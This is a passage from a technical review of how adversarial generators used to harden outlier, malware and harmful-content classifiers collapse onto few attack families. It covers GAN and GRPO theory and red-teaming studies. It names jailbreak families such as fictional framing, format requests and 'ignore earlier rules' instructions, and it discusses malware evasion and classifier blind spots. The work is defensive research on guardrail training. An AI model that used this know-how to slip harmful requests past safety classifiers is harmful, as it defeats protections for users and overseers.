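An outlier is a data point unlike the rest, such as a fraudulent payment among ordinary ones. Labeled outliers are scarce, so *Generative Adversarial Active Learning for Unsupervised Outlier Detection* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2018) trains a classifier to separate the real data, most of it normal, from artificial points that stand in for outliers. Random points work poorly when the data have many dimensions, because few of them fall near the real data and the classifier learns only a loose boundary. The paper's first method, SO-GAAL, uses a GAN generator to place the points closer to the real data. The GAN's discriminator then serves as the outlier classifier.

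In a small demonstration, SO-GAAL identified every outlier during the first 100 training steps and still separated outliers from normal points well after 200. Accuracy then fell sharply as the generator and classifier approached equilibrium. The generated points had gathered around one part of the real data, so some normal points had more generated points near them than the true outliers did, and the classifier rated those normal points as more suspicious. Stopping earlier would have avoided this, but without labeled outliers Liu and colleagues had no way to tell when to stop.

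The second method, MO-GAAL, uses ten generators. It sorts the real data into ten groups by the classifier's current score and assigns one generator to each. Each generator is trained to produce samples that score like its own group, so the ten don't all converge on the classifier's highest-scoring point.

Liu and colleagues tested both methods on 14 datasets. They measured the AUC, the probability that the classifier rates a random outlier as more suspicious than a random normal point (0.5 for guessing).

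| Dataset | Random points | One generator | Ten generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast tumors (WDBC) | 0.947 | 0.033 | 0.964 |
| Email spam (SpamBase) | 0.616 | 0.380 | 0.627 |
| Forged stamps (Stamps) | 0.922 | 0.654 | 0.908 |
| Shuttle | 0.273 | 0.902 | 0.907 |
| Waveform | 0.819 | 0.841 | 0.836 |
| Mean of all 14 datasets | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.85 |

*AUC for selected datasets, from Liu and colleagues. The last row averages their published figures.*

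On the tumor data, the classifier trained with one generator ranked almost every benign case as more suspicious than the malignant ones. That dataset has only ten malignant cases, but the averages show a similar problem. A single generator beat random points on nine datasets and lost on five, and some of the losses were large enough to nearly erase its average advantage. In a separate test with 1 to 25 generators, the average rose from 0.7 to 0.84 and then leveled off.

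### Malware classifiers and a measure of coverage

Malware detection is the closest of these fields to guardrails, because malware authors deliberately try to get past classifiers. In *Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN*, Hu and Tan (2017) described each program by which of 160 system functions it calls, and trained a generator called MalGAN to alter the descriptions of malware. When they retrained a classifier on the generated samples, it caught 100% of them. After they retrained MalGAN for a single pass through the data, the classifier caught none of the new samples. They alternated the two steps ten times, with the same results each time.

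The classifier had apparently learned to recognize the generator's current output and little else. Hu and Tan did not measure how varied that output was, so the cause may have been mode collapse or simply the large number of possible changes. Later researchers had trouble getting such strong attacks. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) describes a test of the same architecture in which the classifier caught every generated example. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) reports that malware generators were hard to run reliably and had limited success against stronger classifiers, and that training on correctly labeled generated samples reduced evasion. Retraining can therefore produce the pattern of 100% followed by 0%, but it typically does not.

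Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware*, tried to measure what share of a malware program's possible variants had been covered in training. They allowed changes that add features to a program but none that remove them, so that the malware would keep working. If there are $m$ possible features and a program has $|x|$ of them, it has $2^{m-|x|}$ variants. Their "blind spots covering number" is the average share of these variants that training generates. With 22,761 possible features, the number of variants of a program that has 100 of them is about 6,800 digits long, so the share is effectively zero for any method. In practice, they counted the distinct malware samples seen in training and divided by the number of originals.

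They trained one classifier on unaltered malware and five others on variants from different search procedures, then ran every attack against every classifier.

| Source of training variants | Distinct samples per original | Success rate of the same attack | Success rate of the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | – | 99.7% |
| Search changing one feature at a time | 1.0 | 7.9% | 99.5% |
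| Earlier method by Grosse and colleagues | 1.6 | 15.6% | 69.3% |
| Gradient search with fixed rounding | 2.6 | 6.4% | 99.2% |
| Search changing several features at a time | 3.5 | 7.6% | 68.4% |
| Gradient search with random rounding | 4.0 | 5.9% | 35.0% |

*Coverage and attack success rates, from Al-Dujaili and colleagues.*

The search that changed one feature at a time added almost no variety. The classifier trained on its output stopped that same attack about 92% of the time, but each of the other four attacks succeeded against it more than 90% of the time. Random rounding gave the most variety and the best protection, but it raised the share of harmless programs wrongly flagged from 8.2% to 11.8%. Even this method was fairly repetitive. Training could produce a new variant of each program on each of its 150 passes through the data, but it ended with only about four distinct samples per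 original.

The number of distinct variants a method generates does not fully predict the classifier's robustness. Fixed rounding produced more distinct variants than the method by Grosse and colleagues, but its classifier was far more vulnerable to the attack that worked best against it. Al-Dujaili and colleagues acknowledged that their measure does not account for where the variants lie, and many variants close together may cover only one blind spot.

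*REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect with seven Android malware classifiers and two attackers. One attacker is greedy and deterministic, and reuses a small set of changes. The other learns a strategy by trial and error, so it produces more varied examples during training. After 15 rounds of training against the greedy attacker, the classifiers missed the greedy attacker's malware 35.6% of the time and the unseen learning attacker's 62.4% of the time. Training against the learning attacker instead reduced these rates to 16.3% and 9.9%. McFadden and colleagues attribute the improvement to the wider coverage of the learning attacker's examples, but that attacker was also stronger, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of variety from that of strength. The benefit also varied between classifiers, and for two of the seven, training against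 the learning attacker gave slightly worse protection against the greedy one.

### What carries over to text classifiers

Text is discrete, like the entries in a knowledge graph, so a text generator usually learns from rewards for prompts it has sampled. It can therefore get stuck in the way Bose and colleagues described. Their entropy penalty is harder to transfer to text because they applied it to a list in which every entry was a different answer. A language model can spread its probability over thousands of wordings of the same fictional story, and its entropy would then be high even though it covered only one attack family.

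*On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) tested text classifiers on misspellings and synonym substitutions. A classifier of offensive tweets labeled 11.6% of synonym attacks correctly after normal training, 19.2% after training on misspellings and 43.2% after training on synonyms. Training on four times as many misspellings did not close the gap. The misspelled examples sat close together in the classifier's internal representation, while the synonym examples were more spread out. Synonym training also helped against a second attack, but that attack used synonyms too.

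Narrow training examples don't always leave a blind spot. In the same study, Dyrmishi and colleagues trained network traffic classifiers on unrealistic examples that formed tight clusters, and the classifiers stopped every realistic attack in the test. The unrealistic examples changed the data in nearly the same direction as the realistic attacks, which may explain the result. Whether a narrow generator does harm thus depends partly on how similar its output is to what attackers will use.

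Labels are harder to preserve in text. Adding features to malware leaves it malicious under Al-Dujaili and colleagues' rules, and Bose and colleagues could look up known facts. No such rule exists for whether a rewritten request is still harmful, because that depends on its meaning. Text retrieval, where a model learns to match questions with relevant passages, has a similar problem. Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, found that some hard negatives were relevant passages and used language models to relabel them. This raised scores on a standard benchmark by 0.7 to 1.4 points. *ARHN* (2026) describes such wrong labels as a persistent source of noise.

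The tumors and knowledge-graph facts in the earlier tests also stayed the same after training, but people who attack a classifier can change their methods. McFadden and colleagues simulated this by training malware classifiers against an attacker limited to half of the available changes. That attacker succeeded 8.7% of the time. When they gave it the other half, its success rate rose to 91.3%, even though the training had used their more varied attacker. Malware authors are more constrained than people writing jailbreaks, because their changes must keep the program working.

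## Why rewarding a generator for fooling a classifier narrows its attacks

A GAN's objective registers a loss when the generator drops part of the real data. A generator that writes prompts to fool a harmful-content classifier has no data distribution to match. Let $r(x)$ be the reward for a prompt $x$, which is the chance that it gets past the classifier with its harmful meaning intact. The generator's objective is the average reward over its own output distribution $q$:

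$$J(q)=\sum_x q(x)\,r(x)$$

A generator can maximize $J$ by writing only the single most reliable prompt, just as a GAN generator facing a frozen discriminator can collapse to one output. Collapse isn't the solution of the whole GAN game, but here it remains the solution until the classifier changes, because nothing else can make another prompt earn a higher reward. *Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same objective, with the toxicity of a chat model's reply as the reward, and also describes a generator that produces one high-reward prompt with high probability.

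If several prompts tie for the highest reward, any mixture of them is also optimal. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) proves this for language models that learn to solve problems with a checker marking each answer right or wrong. A model that always gives the same correct answer scores as well as one that spreads its probability evenly over all the correct answers. Ties are also likely when the reward comes from a classifier. A classifier normally gives the same verdict every time it sees a given prompt, so under a pass-or-fail reward every prompt that fools it earns 1, and varying among those prompts neither raises nor lowers the generator's reward.

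### The optimum under a penalty for leaving the reference model

Developers rarely maximize the reward alone, partly because a generator can drift into gibberish. Kwon and colleagues report that toxicity classifiers may give gibberish a score of 0.2 to 0.3, which is enough for a generator to settle on it. The usual safeguard is the penalty from Deng and colleagues' min-max game, which holds the generator close to a fixed reference model $q_{\mathrm{ref}}$:

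$$\max_q\;\sum_x q(x)\,r(x)\;-\;\beta\sum_x q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{q_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)}$$

The second sum is the KL divergence. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best $q$ in a few lines. The probabilities must add up to 1, so the derivation adds a multiplier $\lambda$ for that constraint and sets the derivative with respect to each $q(x)$ to zero:

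$$r(x)-\beta\Big(\log\frac{q(x)}{q_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)}+1\Big)+\lambda=0$$

Solving for $q(x)$ gives

$$q^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,q_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x)}{\beta}\Big)$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The objective is strictly concave, so this is the only maximum. The best generator is the reference model with each prompt's probability multiplied by an exponential function of its reward.

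Suppose the reference model produces four attack families equally often, and prompts from these families get past the classifier 80%, 70%, 60% and 50% of the time. The reward differs by 0.1 between neighboring families, so at the optimum the generator produces the better one $\exp(0.1/\beta)$ times as often as the other. That factor is 2.7 when $\beta$ is 0.1 and 148 when $\beta$ is 0.02.

| $\beta$ | 80% family | 70% family | 60% family | 50% family | Overall success rate |
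|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 65% |
| 1 | 29% | 26% | 24% | 21% | 66% |
| 0.1 | 64% | 24% | 9% | 3% | 75% |
| 0.02 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.005% | 0.00003% | 80% |

*Each family's share of the optimal generator's output.*

Lowering $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.02 raises the success rate by only five points but removes nearly all the variety. A developer who monitored only the success rate would think the generator was improving.

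*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from the same formula that the generator can't collapse onto a few options, because the optimum gives every option some probability if the reference model does. This is mathematically correct, but some of those probabilities are tiny. In the last row of the table, the 60% family has a probability of about one in 22,000 and the 50% family about one in 3.3 million, so a round of a few thousand prompts would most likely contain neither. Deng and colleagues' "non-degenerate" condition has the same weakness.

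In their game the reward is the classifier's loss, $-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$, so the exponential becomes $p_\theta(y\mid x)^{-1/\beta}$. If the reference model is equally likely to write two rewrites, and the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 10% on the first and 90% on the second, the generator's best reply produces the first nine times as often when $\beta$ is 1, and about 3.5 billion times as often when $\beta$ is 0.1.

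### Families that succeed equally often

For any two prompts, $Z$ cancels out of the ratio of their probabilities:

$$\frac{q^*(x_1)}{q^*(x_2)}=\frac{q_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_1)}{q_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_2)}\;\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x_1)-r(x_2)}{\beta}\Big)$$

If the rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 and the ratio stays as it was in the reference model, whatever the value of $\beta$. A reference model that writes fictional framings 90 times as often as translations will keep doing so, even if both fool the classifier every time. For translations to become as common, their success rate would have to be higher by $\beta\log 90$, which is 45 percentage points when $\beta$ is 0.1 and 9 points when it is 0.02. No setting of $\beta$ evens out the families, because a strong penalty preserves the reference model's imbalance and a weak one lets small differences in success decide the outcome.

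GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) worked out these consequences for reinforcement learning on language models in general in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. They found that the optimum tends to have a single peak under common settings, with either a weak KL penalty or equal rewards for all correct answers. When it does, an algorithm that optimizes perfectly will produce a narrow model. At 0.001, their example of a weak penalty, the optimum is effectively a single solution.

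Goodfellow had doubted that the choice of divergence explains collapse in GANs, and GX-Chen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about language models. They found that coverage depends mainly on the strength of the KL penalty and on how rewards compare with reference probabilities. The KL divergence isn't symmetric, but with a penalty in either direction, a narrow range of outputs can be optimal.

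### Group-relative updates

A generator reaches its optimum, if at all, through thousands of small updates, and these can narrow its output further. The generators in the experiments below learn by group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method for training language models to reason. For each harmful request, the generator writes a group of prompts, and each prompt gets a score, called its advantage, relative to the rest of the group:

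$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

Here $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update makes prompts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

Suppose a group of 16 prompts contains three fictional framings and one translation that succeed, and twelve prompts from other families that fail. Each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. Each successful prompt gets the same credit, so fictional framing gets three times as much in total as translation, and the next group will probably contain more fictional framings. A family absent from the group gets no credit, however well it would have worked. With groups of 16, a family that makes up 1% of the output appears in only 15% of groups. Lochab and colleagues argue that a family becomes practically unrecoverable once its probability falls well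 below one divided by the group size. The threshold is probably less sharp for a real generator, because it also learns from groups written for other requests.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, found the same pressure without any sampling noise. They analyzed a simplified model with one adjustable score for each outcome, trained by exact gradient ascent on the average reward. If $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $i$ and $a_i$ is the amount by which its reward exceeds the average, then

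$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i a_i-p_j a_j$$

Suppose fictional framings make up 40% of the output and translations 10%, and both always succeed while everything else fails. The average reward is 0.5, so $a$ is 0.5 for both families. The terms on the right are 0.20 and 0.05, so fictional framing increases its lead even though it works no better than translation. Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is unavoidable under this objective and that a KL penalty only pushes against it. For families with equal rewards, that seems too strong a prediction for real training runs. As failures disappear, the average reward approaches 1 and $a$ approaches zero. The pressure towards collapse therefore weakens, and a run may well end before the collapse is complete.

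*The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) models the update differently and finds that GRPO preserves the relative odds of successful outputs on average. Random sampling errors still shift those odds from one update to the next, and the method does not restore them. The two accounts differ on whether the leading family has a systematic advantage, but in both, variety can erode even when all the families work equally well. Lochab and colleagues ran a simulation in which correct outputs started out equally likely. GRPO amplified whichever one happened to be overrepresented in the samples, until the model collapsed onto a single arbitrary output.

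He, Fried and Welleck observed the effect in a full-sized language model, which they trained with GRPO to write mathematical proofs that a computer can check without error (*Rewarding the Unlikely*, 2025). For the first 800 training problems, they ranked the correct proofs by their probability before training and checked which had become more likely afterward. Training usually raised the probability of proofs that were already likely, but almost never raised that of the rarest ones. The trained model solved more problems than the original when both had up to 16 attempts per problem, but fewer when both had several hundred.

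He et al. attribute this bias to the optimizer, not to the GRPO objective, which in principle favors rare successes as much as common ones. When they took two gradient steps on each batch instead of one, the model solved 8,008 of the 9,600 training problems, up from 7,860. They had also strengthened the KL penalty, so the extra steps may not explain the whole gain.

These results apply less directly to DuoGuard's generator, which learned by direct preference optimization. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* predicts that this method evens out the probabilities of preferred outputs but doesn't favor outputs that differ in concept. An even spread over many wordings of the same story would satisfy the method's objective.

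### Three generators with different entropy controls

If a generator narrows because its choices become too predictable, keeping those choices random might help. A team at Microsoft tested this idea in June 2026 in *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues). They trained three copies of a 14-billion-parameter generator for 200 steps each, against the chat model GPT-4.1 as the defender. The reward combined a judge's score for the defender's reply with a score for the prompt's coherence and its faithfulness to the request and to an assigned strategy.

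The copies differed only in how training controlled token entropy, which measures the generator's uncertainty about the next token (a word or part of a word). The first copy had no entropy control. The second received a bonus for entropy over the first five tokens of its output, where Bullwinkel and colleagues expected it to commit to a strategy. The bonus applied only when entropy fell below a set level. The third used on-policy entropy-flow optimization (OPEFO), which estimates whether each token's update will raise or lower entropy and rescales the updates so that the two effects cancel.

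Bullwinkel and colleagues then had each generator write eight prompts for every request in a test set, and measured the prompts' variety in two ways. Self-BLEU measures how much each prompt overlaps in short word sequences with the others for the same request, so a lower score means more varied wording. For the second measure, a separate model computes an embedding of each prompt to represent its meaning. Embedding diversity is the average cosine distance between the embeddings of prompts for the same request.

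| | No control | Entropy bonus | OPEFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy at the end of training | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Embedding diversity (higher is more varied) | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Attack success rate | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |

*Results for three generators, from Bullwinkel and colleagues.*

The entropy bonus improved both measures of variety but lowered success by about ten points. It was also hard to tune. Raising its maximum weight from 0.1 to 0.15 made entropy rise uncontrollably, and the generator wrote incoherent text. OPEFO kept entropy steady and changed little else, apparently because the updates were already close to balanced.

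Bullwinkel and colleagues read samples of the prompts and found that the generator without a control and the one with OPEFO almost always presented the request as part of a thriller or crime novel. The generator with the entropy bonus also used documentaries, screenplays, training courses and consultancy work. They judged this variety superficial because every version still placed the request inside a harmless fictional or professional scenario. It is debatable whether a training course and a crime novel belong to the same attack family, and the published samples cover only a few requests. But even if each framing counts as a separate family, the bonus added only a few.

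Token entropy is a poor measure of how varied a generator's strategies are. An entropy of 1.02 nats per token corresponds to a choice among about 2.8 equally likely tokens at each step. Over a 100-token prompt, that allows roughly $10^{44}$ different texts, all of which could be openings of crime novels. Spreading the same generator evenly over eight attack families would add at most $\log 8\approx 2.08$ nats to the entropy of the whole prompt, or about 0.02 per token. The bonus raised entropy by 0.58 nats per token, so nearly all the increase must have come from more varied wording.

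Bullwinkel and colleagues similarly concluded that GRPO rewards whichever framing reliably works and doesn't encourage alternatives. They therefore expect that restoring variety will require a signal about strategy. They also suspect that the narrow attacks explain why the chat model they co-trained remained weak against unfamiliar jailbreaks.

### A reproduction with three runs

Chris Tava, also at Microsoft, reproduced the narrowing with a different defender and a stricter design in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026). Tava paired the same 14-billion-parameter generator with Phi-4-mini, a small chat model. In each round, Tava updated the generator twice and the defender once. For each of its updates, the generator wrote 16 prompts for each of 96 harmful requests, and its only reward was for attacks that a judge counted as successful. Each of the three runs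 lasted 12 rounds, or 24 generator updates.

After every update, Tava had the generator write eight prompts for each of 26 other requests and measured attack diversity retention:

$$\mathrm{ADR}(u)=\frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)}$$

Here $d_b(u)$ is the average embedding distance between the prompts for request $b$ after update $u$, and update 0 is the untrained generator. An ADR of 0.75 means the prompts have lost a quarter of their original spread. Before training, Tava set 0.75 as the threshold for calling the attacks less diverse, and required the whole confidence interval to lie below it while the generator remained effective.

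| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR at the final check | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| ADR at the final check, prompts of similar length | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Requests where the first prompt succeeded, before and after | 4% → 85% | 0% → 58% | 0% → 77% |
| Average prompt length at the end, relative to the start | 1.89 | 1.16 | 2.07 |
| Hypothetical framing's share of successes at the last update | 79% | 63% | 32% |

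*Results of three co-training runs, from Tava.*

All three runs lost 37% to 39% of their spread while their success rates rose sharply. These success rates are for attacks on the untrained defender, so they reflect changes in the generator alone. In two runs, spread rose before it fell, reaching 1.41 times its original value after one update in Run 1 and 1.66 times after two in Run 2. A developer who measured spread only in the early rounds could have concluded that training was broadening the attacks.

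Tava also sorted the successful prompts into seven families by comparing each prompt's embedding with a short description of each family.

| Family | Untrained generator | First three updates | Last three updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical or fictional framing | 0% | 14.4% | 63.2% |
| Request for another format, such as a list or translation | 65.0% | 53.2% | 15.7% |
| Harmless-looking backstory | 0% | 10.4% | 11.1% |
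| Instruction to ignore earlier rules | 30.0% | 16.8% | 7.7% |
| Role play | 0% | 3.9% | 2.2% |
| Obfuscation | 5.0% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Claim of authority | 0% | 0.7% | 0% |

*Shares of successful prompts, pooled over the three runs, from Tava. The first column covers only 20 successes.*

Format requests led at the start, but hypothetical framing dominated by the end. If the generator had only amplified the successes it already produced most often, format requests should have stayed ahead. Hypothetical framing probably overtook them because it worked better against this defender or this judge, as in the example with success rates of 80% and 50%. A bias in the judge would affect the reward and therefore which family dominates, and Tava had no human audit to distinguish such a bias from a real weakness in the defender.

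Prompt length complicates the measurement because longer prompts tend to have more similar embeddings. Even before training, the average distance was about 0.25 among the shortest third of pairs and 0.20 among the longest. Prompts roughly doubled in length in two of the runs, which would have lowered ADR even without any change in strategy. When Tava compared only pairs of similar length, the estimated loss shrank to between 28% and 32%. The intervals for these adjusted figures were all below 1 but extended above 0.75, so there was clearly a loss, but it may have been less than a quarter.

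The adjustment is also imperfect, because by the end nearly all pairs in Runs 1 and 3 fell into the longest band, which had no upper limit. But prompts in Run 2 became only 16% longer and lost as much spread as those in the other runs, so length can't be the whole explanation.

None of the runs had met the criterion at the checks after rounds 4 and 8. Tava stopped them after round 12, earlier than planned and partly for budget reasons, when recent measurements had already put all three below the threshold. Spread fluctuated during the runs (in Run 1, ADR recovered from 0.66 to 0.83 within two updates), so stopping at a favorable moment makes the final intervals look more certain than they are. Tava acknowledges this and reports that the planned tests on held-out requests never took place. Spread had been falling in every run for many updates, so the early stop casts more doubt on the exact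 percentages than on the direction of the change.

Run 3 is the most interesting exception. Its successes at the last update were 32% hypothetical framing, 30% harmless-looking backstories, 19% format requests and 17% instructions to ignore earlier rules. Tava measured this variety with family entropy, which is 0 when every success comes from one family and 1 when successes are spread evenly over all seven families and an "other" category. Run 1's entropy fell to between 0.29 and 0.38 over its last four updates, while Run 3's stayed between 0.60 and 0.71 throughout. By this measure Run 3 hardly narrowed, although it lost as much embedding spread as Run 1. Its two largest families are also similar, and Bullwinkel and colleagues would probably have counted both as a request inside a harmless scenario.

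### Where in the loop the narrowing starts

A follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), compared the earlier co-training loop with two variants that each changed one thing. One froze the defender, and the other halved the generator's learning rate. After 12 updates, the generator facing a frozen defender had kept 49.6% of its spread, compared with 89.1% for the co-trained generator.

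This agrees with the theory that the best attack on a fixed defender stays the best, while a defender that learns to refuse it forces the generator to look for others. Training the defender delayed the narrowing but didn't prevent it. The size of the delay is uncertain because each version had only one run. All three co-trained runs in the earlier study had fallen below 0.75 at least once by update 12, so 0.891 may be unusually high. But the frozen version's 0.496 is lower than any of those runs reached by the end of training.

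Tava also looked for the narrowing inside individual updates. From the first update onward, successful prompts were closer together than the generator's prompts as a whole. A prompt was 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed if its nearest neighbor in the previous round had succeeded, and 5 to 16 points more likely if it shared the most common four-word opening. GRPO updates the generator based on these differences in success, so each round starts from a slightly narrower generator. The size of the updates and the random selection of training examples had little effect on the narrowing.

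Together, these observations point to the success-only reward as the source. They don't prove it, since no version of the experiment changed the reward.

### What each diversity measure can miss

Self-BLEU measures only how much wording the outputs share, so a generator would get a good diversity score whether it told the same cover story in eight different vocabularies or used eight different strategies.

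Embeddings should do better because they represent meaning, but most of a prompt's meaning is its subject. In *CoFiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared prompts for 50 harmful requests, using two lists of strategies and two embedding models. With one of the lists and one of the models, average similarity was 0.717 for prompts with the same request and strategy, 0.649 for prompts with the same request but different strategies, and 0.347 for prompts with the same strategy but different requests. An average over prompts for different requests would therefore mostly measure variety of topic. Bullwinkel and colleagues and Tava avoided this by comparing only prompts for the same request.

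Even then, strategy has a limited effect on the result. In Song and colleagues' data, switching all the prompts for a request from different strategies to the same one would reduce the average distance from 0.351 to 0.283, leaving 81% of the spread. Across their four combinations of strategy list and embedding model, the figure ranges from 71% to 81%. A generator could therefore end up using only one strategy and still pass a test that set the limit at 75% of the original spread.

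Tava used a different embedding model and different prompts, so the comparison is rough, but the drop to between 61% and 63% is larger than a change of strategy alone would produce in Song and colleagues' data. Greater length and repeated templates may account for the rest. If so, they would also explain why Run 3 lost so much spread while its successes were still divided among four families.

Family entropy has the opposite weakness because, as Song and colleagues point out, strategy labels don't capture repetition within a strategy. For example, prompts can reuse the same researcher persona and demand the same output format, with only the request changed. Family entropy also depends on the list of families. Tava's labels assign one family to each prompt, even when it combines several techniques. They also come from the same embedding model as ADR, so they aren't independent evidence. Because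 the labels cover only successful prompts, family entropy can change when the defender changes, even if the generator writes the same mix of prompts.

Counting near-duplicates doesn't require a list. In Tava's runs, the share of pairs with a similarity above 0.95 rose from at most 4.5% to between 13% and 21%. Most pairs were still below the cutoff, but two paraphrases of the same template can easily fall below it too.

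Each measure of diversity has different gaps, so it helps to combine them. *F-GRPO* (2026), a study of mathematical reasoning, pairs embedding distance with a language-model judge that separates rewordings of the same argument from real changes of approach. A measure also becomes less reliable once training rewards it. *PIPETTE* (2026) studies generators that write prompt injections (instructions planted in material a model will read). It finds that a generator can earn a diversity bonus by rewording a few strategies, while its estimated coverage of unseen attacks levels off.

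None of these measures compares the generator with real attackers. ADR uses the untrained generator as its baseline, and 19 of that generator's 20 successful prompts came from two families. A generator could keep all its original variety and still never write the kinds of prompt the classifier will receive after release.

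## How a narrow generator leaves gaps in the classifier

A narrow generator can weaken a classifier in four ways: some attacks never appear in training, the classifier may rely on surface features of those that do, later training rounds can undo the effects of earlier ones, and the generator can supply mislabeled texts. Most of the direct evidence comes from the training loops of Apple, DuoGuard and CHILLGuard. Their developers report results by dataset, language or category of harm, not by attack family, so the evidence for some of these effects rests more on how training works than on measurement.

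### No examples, no correction

Let $c_k$ be the share of attack family $k$ in the training data and $L_k$ the classifier's average loss on that family. A gradient step of size $\eta$ on the whole mixture changes the loss on family $j$ by about

$$\Delta L_j\approx-\eta\sum_k c_k\,\nabla L_j\cdot\nabla L_k$$

If the generator never writes examples from family $j$, then $c_j=0$ and the term that directly corrects errors on $j$ disappears. Training then affects $j$ only through spillover from other families, which helps when the same weight change lowers both losses and harms when the gradients point in opposite directions. If there is little spillover, the classifier handles family $j$ much as it did after pretraining and training on earlier labeled data.

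Spillover can be large. Deng and colleagues trained a small classifier on English data, then added French data, and tested it on translations of an OpenAI moderation benchmark. Their measure, F1, combines precision (the share of flagged texts that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful texts flagged). Adding French raised F1 by 7.4 points on the Spanish version and 12.9 on the German one, though neither language was in the training data. So a family missing from training does not have to become a blind spot. But spillover may be weaker between a crime novel and a request for another output format, which probably have less in common than two European languages.

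Ilin and colleagues trained a classifier on generated examples, and it did poorly on the same OpenAI benchmark. Its F1 was 0.615, compared with 0.814 for the best earlier system. They suspected that the benchmark contained categories of harm that their training sets barely covered, but did not test this.

Ordinary testing can miss a gap of this kind. *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) shows this with images of handwritten digits. Zhang and colleagues slightly altered the contrast and background of test images for a classifier that Madry and colleagues had trained on adversarial pixel changes. The classifier still identified about 98% of the digits correctly. Zhang and colleagues then searched for small pixel changes that would cause errors, and succeeded on 9.7% of the original images and 99.95% of those with the largest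 alteration. They call the altered images "blind spots" in a narrower sense than the one used for guardrails, since the classifier identifies them correctly until someone attacks.

Lower contrast explains part of the increase, because the same pixel change does more damage to a fainter digit. With contrast reduced by 10%, the search succeeded on 75.2% of images, but on only 15.2% when the permitted change was also reduced by 10%. When the background was lightened as well, the search succeeded on 82.5% of images even under the smaller limit, so contrast can't explain the whole increase.

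Zhang and colleagues attribute the weakness to distance from the training data. Among unaltered test images, attacks succeeded more often on those farther from their five nearest training images in the network's internal representation. But the altered images were hardly any farther away by this measure, so distance doesn't explain the most dramatic result very well. A property of these digits may explain it. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) note that the images are nearly black and white, and that rounding each pixel to black or white gives similar robustness without adversarial training. A classifier that had learned such a rule would lose its protection once the background moved toward gray.

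### Shortcuts in the favored framing

A text classifier can learn a similar shortcut from a generator that mostly uses one framing. Suppose the training data contain 1,000 harmful prompts, of which 900 are framed as fiction, and 1,000 harmless prompts, of which 20 are. A classifier that flags all fiction and nothing else labels 94% of the data correctly. But it would miss every harmful request in another framing and flag every novelist's request for help with a plot.

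Further training corrects this only slowly. Once the classifier gives fictional prompts a 98% probability of being harmful, its loss on the 900 harmful ones is about 0.02 each, so training on them does little to teach it what the requests have in common. The correction has to come from the other 100 harmful prompts and the 20 harmless stories. If the generator narrows further, both groups become a smaller share of the data.

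If the generator also rewrites harmless prompts, the training loop has a built-in way to correct a classifier that begins to flag harmless fiction. The generator is rewarded for writing the fiction that the classifier wrongly flags, and those examples enter the training data with the right label. If harmless fiction became as common there as harmful fiction, fictional framing alone would no longer predict the label. A generator that writes only harmful prompts doesn't provide this correction. DuoGuard's generator starts from both harmful and harmless seeds, and Qi and colleagues' *DARWIN* also uses disguised harmless prompts.

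Deng and colleagues blame shortcut learning for many false alarms, so they also adjusted their seed data. They removed some of the harmful posts that contained the words "kill" or "suicide", and added medical and legal questions as harmless examples of sensitive vocabulary. These measures target words, and a framing such as a crime novel is harder to filter because it can be written without any particular word.

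Ilin and colleagues noticed a related problem. When the classifier had trained too little, the generator could fool it with trivial examples, and the classifier overfitted to them. The researchers recommend training the classifier for at least three passes through the data before the generator starts to learn from the classifier's mistakes.

### Forgetting in a two-family game

The classifier may also lose protection it once had. Suppose attackers and the generator can use two families of attack, fiction and translation. Harmless story and translation prompts each make up 20% of harmless traffic. A strict setting for one family catches 90% of its attacks but wrongly flags 10% of the harmless prompts of that kind, which is 2% of all harmless traffic. A lenient setting catches 10% of the attacks and flags almost no harmless prompts. If the developer allows false alarms on only 2% of harmless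 traffic, the classifier can be strict on one family but not on both.

| | Generator writes fiction | Generator writes translations |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier strict on fiction | 10% | 90% |
| Classifier strict on translations | 90% | 10% |

*Attack success rate in an invented two-family game.*

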